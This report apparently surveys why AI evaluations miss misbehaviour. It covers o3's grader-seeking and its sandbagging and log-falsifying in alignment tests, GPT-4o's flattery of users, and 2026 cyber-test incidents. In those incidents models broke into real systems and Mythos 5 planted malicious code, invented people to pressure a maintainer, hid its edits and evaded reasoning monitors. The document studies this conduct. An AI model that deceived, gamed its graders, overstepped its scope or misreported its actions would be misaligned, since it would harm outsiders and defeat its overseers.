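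More metagaming did not consistently improve the model's behaviour. In many of the alignment scenarios, the rate of bad behaviour rose or stayed high. Later training, including safety training, had very different effects across scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before later training | Metagaming, released o3 | Bad behaviour, before | Bad behaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
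| Answering badly on purpose so as not to lose abilities | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The apparent success in the log scenario may be real, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight. In the other scenario, metagaming and bad behaviour both increased, so the result is harder to explain as the model behaving well for a tester.

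In ordinary use, metagaming was rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT turns from public use. These samples came from different models and mostly involved nothing like an alignment test, so they do not show how a model would reason in a rare, high-stakes situation in real use.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

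A model that does what its developer intends and one that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where the reward conflicts with the developer's intention. Writing the conflict into the prompt isn't enough, because some models recognise the test and side with the user for that reason.

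In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

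The researchers tested checkpoints of o3 (versions saved at different points in training) from the same capability-focused stage, before any safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
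|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about what the grader wanted multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The leadership always wanted the opposite, so the late version mostly did what the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. Such a model could pass every honesty test whose grader it predicted would reward honesty, like the misaligned models in the Bayesian example that pass 90 per cent of the time. Unlike a deceptively aligned model, it would not need a secret long-term plan to do this.

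Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, such as the grader or the user. It mostly identified the right party, but had trouble with the model trained to please users. They also checked it using harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints of o3, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences rose on average, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

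The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The extra training may also have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, after training on either set of documents, the early version broke fewer promises than before, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. The results do not apply directly to the o3 that people used, because it had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. They show that training for capability can make a model more responsive to its grader, but they do not show that safety training fails to correct this.

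### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can make test scenarios more realistic. Igor Ivanov reports building scheming tests that models could not distinguish from real use. But superficial changes are not enough. In other work by Ivanov, summarised by Longterm Wiki, models estimated a 0.90 to 0.98 probability that a scenario was a test, and rewriting lowered this only to between 0.80 and 0.90. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely more on context, so removing tidy formatting may also help less with them.

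Realistic tests might lead models to suspect they are always being tested, even in real use. Ivanov considers this acceptable, because a test stays informative as long as the model can't tell it from real use. A model that always expects an observer may behave in real use as it does in tests, at least until something convinces it that nobody is watching.

Testers can also start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. They reported that models could barely distinguish the result from ordinary use. Li and colleagues found that this method still has a weakness because the earlier turns carry the style of the model that wrote them. Even replacing nine messages did not stop that style from influencing whether a model judged the conversation to be real. They suggest using conversations from the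 same family of models as the model under test.

Real conversations are of limited use for alignment testing because they contain few of the situations in which serious misbehaviour would matter most, and because they come from people who used earlier, less capable systems. A developer can use them to estimate how often a new model flatters users, but they are less useful for predicting what it would do with access to a company's servers.

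A third approach is to read the model's internal activity, which may reflect that it is being tested even when its written reasoning does not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple statistical detectors could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. That is better than chance but leaves many errors, and a detector may be responding to a prompt's style or topic rather than to the model's belief that it is being tested.

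Researchers can suppress the signals inside a model that mark a situation as a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to act differently during tests. With the signals suppressed, it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew this was the correct result because they had built the difference into the model. Nobody knows the correct result for an ordinary model. When Anthropic suppressed such signals in Sonnet 4.5, it found a higher rate of blackmail, which may be closer to the model's real tendency or partly a side effect of altering the model.

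These methods require access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. O'Brien recommends standards that would give independent evaluators this access and more time. Højmark's method requires even more access, because testers have to train copies of the model. Its advantage is that the prompt doesn't have to mention a grader, and the researchers think it could help study other traits that test awareness makes hard to measure. They are unsure how long it will work, since a more capable model might detect that the belief was implanted.

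## GPT-4o, a model users liked and its maker withdrew

A model can also pass its tests because none of them covers the behaviour that goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the new version did well in evaluations and a trial group of users liked it. Within days OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered people less, but brought GPT-4o back because so many users objected.

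### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

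This can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data favour the flattering one by two points. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs data 20 per cent, the frank answer leads by (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60 and 40 per cent, the frank answer trails by (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 1) = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

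Before launch, the company had the following evidence.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on conversations | Some felt the model was slightly off and worried about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
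| Sycophancy test | – | None in the launch process |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Its researchers had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. A few testers were uneasy, but the scores were good and users were satisfied. OpenAI sided with the users and went ahead with the launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

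The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs ratings, which the update had been trained to earn. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on the test, just as the highest-rated of many answers tends to look better than it is.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had been baiting the chatbot with absurd questions. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI said the update had also validated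 doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could do more harm than silly praise.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published the week of the rollback, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the later account, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

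### What OpenAI's account can establish

The account is good evidence of what OpenAI did and when. Millions of people could see the release and the rollback, and a company has little reason to falsely admit that it had no sycophancy test and overrode its own testers.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It could have measured the effect of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by retraining the model without them and comparing the two versions, but it reported no such experiment. It also gave no sycophancy rates for the versions before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the withdrawn version was.

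The testers' unease may also look more significant in hindsight than it did at the time. If testers feel that something is slightly off before most launches, including those that go well, their unease before this one was a weak warning. Only OpenAI's records of other launches could show how often testers feel this way.

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, and that managers overrode the warning because they prioritized engagement metrics. If this was the April update, the report conflicts with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, unless the warning came from somewhere else in the company. OpenAI wrote its post-mortem while under criticism, so that document cannot settle the question. Internal messages could, and lawsuits sometimes make such messages public.

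### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a flood of complaints on Reddit. Some users had lost a working routine, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. For others the loss was more personal, and one post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. By 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying users regained access. Altman said that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

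People were reacting to several things at once, including a new model, a new system for choosing between models, and the loss of a choice they had paid for, so their anger is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 gave worse answers. Three sets of measurements help separate the model from the way OpenAI introduced it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o with the fast version of GPT-5 that replaced it. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators compare models in 850 conversations on topics such as life advice and venting, without knowing which model was which. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the one most complaints were about, on 14 scripted emotional conversations. An AI judge scored the replies.

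| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score, lower is better (OpenAI) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Share marked as having sycophancy problems (Surge AI) | 9% | 2% |
| Preferred overall, with 9% ties (Surge AI) | 48% | 43% |
| Empathy, out of 10 (Keeman and Keeman) | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis, out of 10 (Keeman and Keeman) | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice, out of 10 (Keeman and Keeman) | 9.70 | 9.28 |

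### Less flattery and less warmth

GPT-5 was clearly less sycophantic than GPT-4o. OpenAI's scores come from prompts that could draw out a bad reply, so 0.145 does not mean that 14.5 per cent of ordinary replies were sycophantic. In early trials on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 per cent rarer with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent rarer among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model might have learned partly to score well. Surge AI's human evaluators found a similar drop, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

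The same measurements suggest that GPT-4o was still sycophantic after April, when OpenAI withdrew the update and restored a version it described as more balanced. That version may well have been more balanced than the update, but the most recent GPT-4o still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its successor.

GPT-5 was also more accurate than GPT-4o. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI's automatic grader found major factual errors in 44 per cent fewer of GPT-5's replies. But it was worse at withholding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures on exploitative content to be of low severity.

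The evidence on warmth is mixed. Surge AI's evaluators marked over half of both models' replies as robotic, but GPT-4o's less often. They sometimes found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent, though they liked GPT-5's follow-up questions. Surge AI concluded that evaluators had a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's five-point lead could be due to chance because the margin of error is about 6.4 points. Even a real lead of that size is small compared with the backlash. Evaluators who did not know which model they were rating were almost evenly split, so much of the anger may have come from losing a familiar model without warning.

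Keeman and Keeman found that empathy scores stayed the same, but this is too little evidence for their bolder conclusion that GPT-5's critics misdiagnosed the change. The scores came from an AI judge that nobody checked against human experts, and the first author's company sells the scoring tool. A judge that gives every model nearly 9 out of 10 may also miss differences that people notice. The results on crises deserve more attention. In a conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the danger in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. The sample is small, at five runs per model, but a user who found GPT-4o more caring would have had no way of seeing this weakness.

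The newer GPT-5 evidently had plenty of room to improve here too when it was first released. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to distress by 65 to 80 per cent.

Users who thought GPT-5 a step backwards therefore undervalued its honesty and accuracy, but those who missed GPT-4o's manner had lost something real. OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 warmer. In an announcement quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, it promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were sound, a chatbot can be made somewhat warmer without agreeing with people more. However, praising every question is itself mild flattery, and the announcement gave no figures.

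### How users notice flattery, and why some want it

Many users notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. They read selected discussions closely, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

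The most obvious sign of sycophancy was exaggerated praise at the start of a reply. Some users ran tests. One proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported all of them. Others reworded a question to see whether the answer followed their apparent opinion, or asked another company's chatbot the same question.

Comparisons from memory were less dependable. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. But OpenAI withdrew its most notorious update at the end of April, which suggests the opposite. The user may have noticed a later change, but nobody can check without saved answers to the same questions.

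About 8 per cent of the discussions mentioned custom instructions or prompts meant to reduce sycophancy. Users told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, or asked questions that did not reveal which answer they hoped for. Some skipped over the compliments, which saves time but does not correct advice slanted in their favour. Others moved to a different chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

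The researchers counted positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour in 10.0 per cent of discussions and serious concerns in 9.5 per cent. These figures are rough because the search terms included words as general as "conversation" and "attitude", and the word lists cannot reliably be used to identify what a positive word refers to. The study also cannot show how many people notice flattery, because those who miss it have no reason to post about it.

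People who valued ChatGPT's affirmation often described trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and one compared the affirmation to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. Noshin and colleagues argue that developers should therefore adapt sycophancy to the context rather than try to eliminate it.

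The accounts show that people felt helped, though the study did not follow anyone's health. They also describe replies that were not strictly sycophantic. One user, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that it takes courage to seek support, which can be both kind and true. Such a reply becomes sycophantic when the chatbot also tells the person that everyone who disagrees with them is wrong. Another user feared it was doing this to people who had withdrawn from their friends. A developer could train against this kind of reply and still keep the encouragement.

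### The case for keeping GPT-4o

Users who wanted GPT-4o back posted under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One person used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

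Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Wu defined categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into them. Almost 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
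|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

Much of the users' case for keeping GPT-4o does not depend on whether it was well aligned. People who have spent months learning to work with a model lose the benefit of that effort when it disappears, whatever its faults. Users also had reason to complain about how OpenAI treated them. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could move emotional conversations to a different model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In October, according to The Decoder, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, and three months later OpenAI announced that it would retire the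 model.

The claim that GPT-4o was good for its users is harder to judge. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. That would be a major benefit, and the sycophancy scores do not measure it. But users can judge whether a chatbot comforted them more easily than whether its advice was sound, and people tend to trust a chatbot that takes their side more than one that criticises them. Users may therefore have been devoted to GPT-4o because it helped them, because it flattered them, or both. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was harsher in November 2025, calling the model "an insufficiently aligned model".

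The posts also cannot show how many users agreed. Lai studied posts from 381 accounts and Wu from 6,270, and both looked only at people who used the campaign's hashtag.

### Retirement and lawsuits

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the model's popularity, because only paying users could select it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it, still a small minority.

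More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, including one that demanded Altman's retirement instead. OpenAI went ahead on the planned date. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported another motive: officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. OpenAI's announcement did not mention this.

By then the company faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that GPT-4o put engagement ahead of safety. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases to be coordinated at the end of January. The order lets the courts handle shared evidence and legal questions together, but it does not decide whether the allegations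 are true.

OpenAI's admissions about the April update do not settle these cases either. That update was live for less than a week, so claims about months of conversations must also concern other versions. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. This count does not show that GPT-4o was more harmful than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days and would appear in many such reports anyway. To establish that GPT-4o caused a particular death, a court would need the conversations themselves and evidence about the person's life and health.

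The litigation has since grown. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate suit over a murder and suicide to proceed alongside a related state case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October on a range of claims similar to earlier ones against Meta. By 1 December the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible.

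## Harmful actions in 2026 by models rated low-risk

GPT-4o's users had little evidence beyond their own conversations. Developers and government testers see far more of what a model does, but in 2026 they also failed to anticipate some serious misbehaviour. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, as very low. In July, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real programmer's project during a test by UK AISI. The same month, Anthropic discovered that during its own tests, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems.

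### What the April judgments covered

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, rated a different model from Mythos 5 and assessed a specific risk. The risk was that an AI model with extensive access inside a powerful organisation might, on its own initiative, tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. A model could do this by undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company's control or running inside the company without permission. Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

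The assessment left out dangers from customers' use of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given only selected customers access. It also left out honest mistakes. It did mention that Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete a difficult task, the kind of behaviour that later caused trouble. Anthropic judged that this willingness did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm.

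Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour alignment review before its staff used the model more widely. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only after that review, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

UK AISI's reassuring result was narrower still. The institute ran sabotage tests similar to those of Souly and colleagues on Mythos Preview and three other Claude models. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that none of them sabotaged safety research unprompted. The institute also tested whether the models would continue sabotage already under way, which this result does not cover. Neither test measured what a model would do to outsiders to win a hacking exercise.

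Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before its release did not fill this gap. They showed that the model was sometimes reckless, but Anthropic later said they had given no warning of misalignment as severe as what followed.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

All the incidents began in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. Many of these evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

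On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open.

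Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and the model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually identified the system as real but continued.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

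In the last run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

About one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. Most of the runs probably never reached the real internet, so this rate does not show how a model behaves once it gets there. The search also missed a fourth incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan flagged, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other Claude models.

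### The attack on a software project

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. It stopped the tests within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, which compared seven models on two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

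| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then invented several people to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* quotes the institute as saying that it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person.

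Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs, about one in five, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. The other five models' 44 clean runs are also limited evidence. Even if all five models behaved identically, those runs would be consistent with misbehaviour in up to about 6.6 per cent of runs.

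### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its own three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model). Its prompts had told Claude to hack a target and wrongly said there was no internet access. Anthropic thought Claude had therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

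By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both operational security and the models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, it called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It also regretted making strong claims there about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

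Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information that the model had received during the software library attack, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly described incoming information as a sign of the real internet only about 1 per cent of the time. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

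The researchers also restarted the run from a point just before the model committed to publishing the package, and changed the information it was given. When the signs that the internet was real were stronger, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, roughly as often as before. So a mistaken belief that the internet was simulated cannot fully explain the attack.

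Mythos 5 did respond when told bluntly, in one line, that the server was on the public internet and was not a replica. In those runs it never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model immediately in 90 per cent of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already following that course.

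Another experiment weakened the encouraging example from July. The researchers restarted the unreleased model's run from the point where it had recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped or scaled back the attack in only 5.5 per cent of these replays. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would stop within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time. But if a model that continues once tends to keep going, it might never stop. The July account had treated a single, possibly lucky run as a sign of progress.

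All these experiments are limited because they often restarted the models after the harmful behaviour had begun, used another model to simulate outside systems' responses, and relied heavily on AI graders. Anthropic places more weight on comparisons between versions of the same run than on the exact percentages. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it found some hints that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about the simulation, but it considers them inconclusive.

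### Whether flawed training was to blame

Anthropic suspects that training exercises contributed. Some let models earn rewards by cheating, and others were impossible to complete honestly. During a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged problems such as these in more than 10 per cent of the exercises it was using. It also admitted that its staff had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed exercises as false positives.

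To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked internal and outside systems. The original model and several released Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that training on many such exercises can produce behaviour similar to that of Mythos 5, but not that such training caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

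Anthropic's September findings complicate this explanation, and the company found no single cause. It found biased reasoning in records of its training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the exercises did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

UK AISI replayed the attack on the software project without connecting any model to the internet. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from such a summary, when it was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some replays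 they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and what it was allowed to do.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the instruction clearly had a large effect.

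Six of the seven models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5, attacked in situations where they recognised the harm when asked. But this finding depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its unreleased research model. Researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real, and in 225 of 300 answers it said it would not attack. In 210 of those cases it continued with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. The model therefore did not openly contradict its answer, but the answer poorly predicted what it did next.

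A user or regulator who relied on these models' answers about harm would have been falsely reassured. A correct answer showed that the model could identify the harm when asked, but not that it would consider the harm while working. The models' reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Models' answers about their own conduct can also be unreliable. A few days before the July alarm, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by UK AISI had been caught cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

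### Explanations for the gap

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish a task shapes the conclusion. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid. Every invalid justification they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

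They also suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Anthropic's finding about reminders fits this explanation, since the instruction became less effective as the model returned to work. This may also help explain why blunt information stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment but not in UK AISI's. Anthropic inserted its statement into the latest information the model had received, whereas UK AISI put its additions into a long summary of earlier work. The two attacks also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested the same wording in both places.

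A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the people and systems that review it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 software library attack, because the model's repeated claims led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic had accepted the same claims in July. But its monitors that check actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

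### Safeguards, internet access and harm

The test conditions make the incidents less alarming in some respects. UK AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests and actions. Anthropic's tests also ran without these safeguards. The company found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model of the same class, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

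This is less reassuring about Mythos 5 itself, which ships without Fable 5's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations for defensive security work. UK AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but some of Anthropic's partners do use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. A classifier can also stop a harmful action without making the model less likely to attempt it, so it reduces the danger but is not evidence of better alignment.

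The tasks encouraged persistence. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The testers also had not told the agents not to deceive people or direct attacks at the open internet. These conditions do not fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's prompts gave Claude a reason to think that real systems were simulated, but the company thought a human participant would probably have realised that the exercise had gone too far when it required searching for money to pay for a phone number.

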